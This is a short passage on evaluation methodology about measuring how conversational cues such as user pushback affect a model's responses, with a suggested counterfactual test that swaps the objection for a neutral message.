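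Reweighting also makes a rare cue count for less in the average, even if the model relies on it heavily and the resulting errors are serious. The builder should therefore report each cue's effect separately. The gap between 18% and 9% does not measure the effect of pushback, because people may push back more often in conversations that are difficult for other reasons. The builder can measure this effect by replacing the objection in real conversations with a neutral message and comparing the model's responses to both versions.
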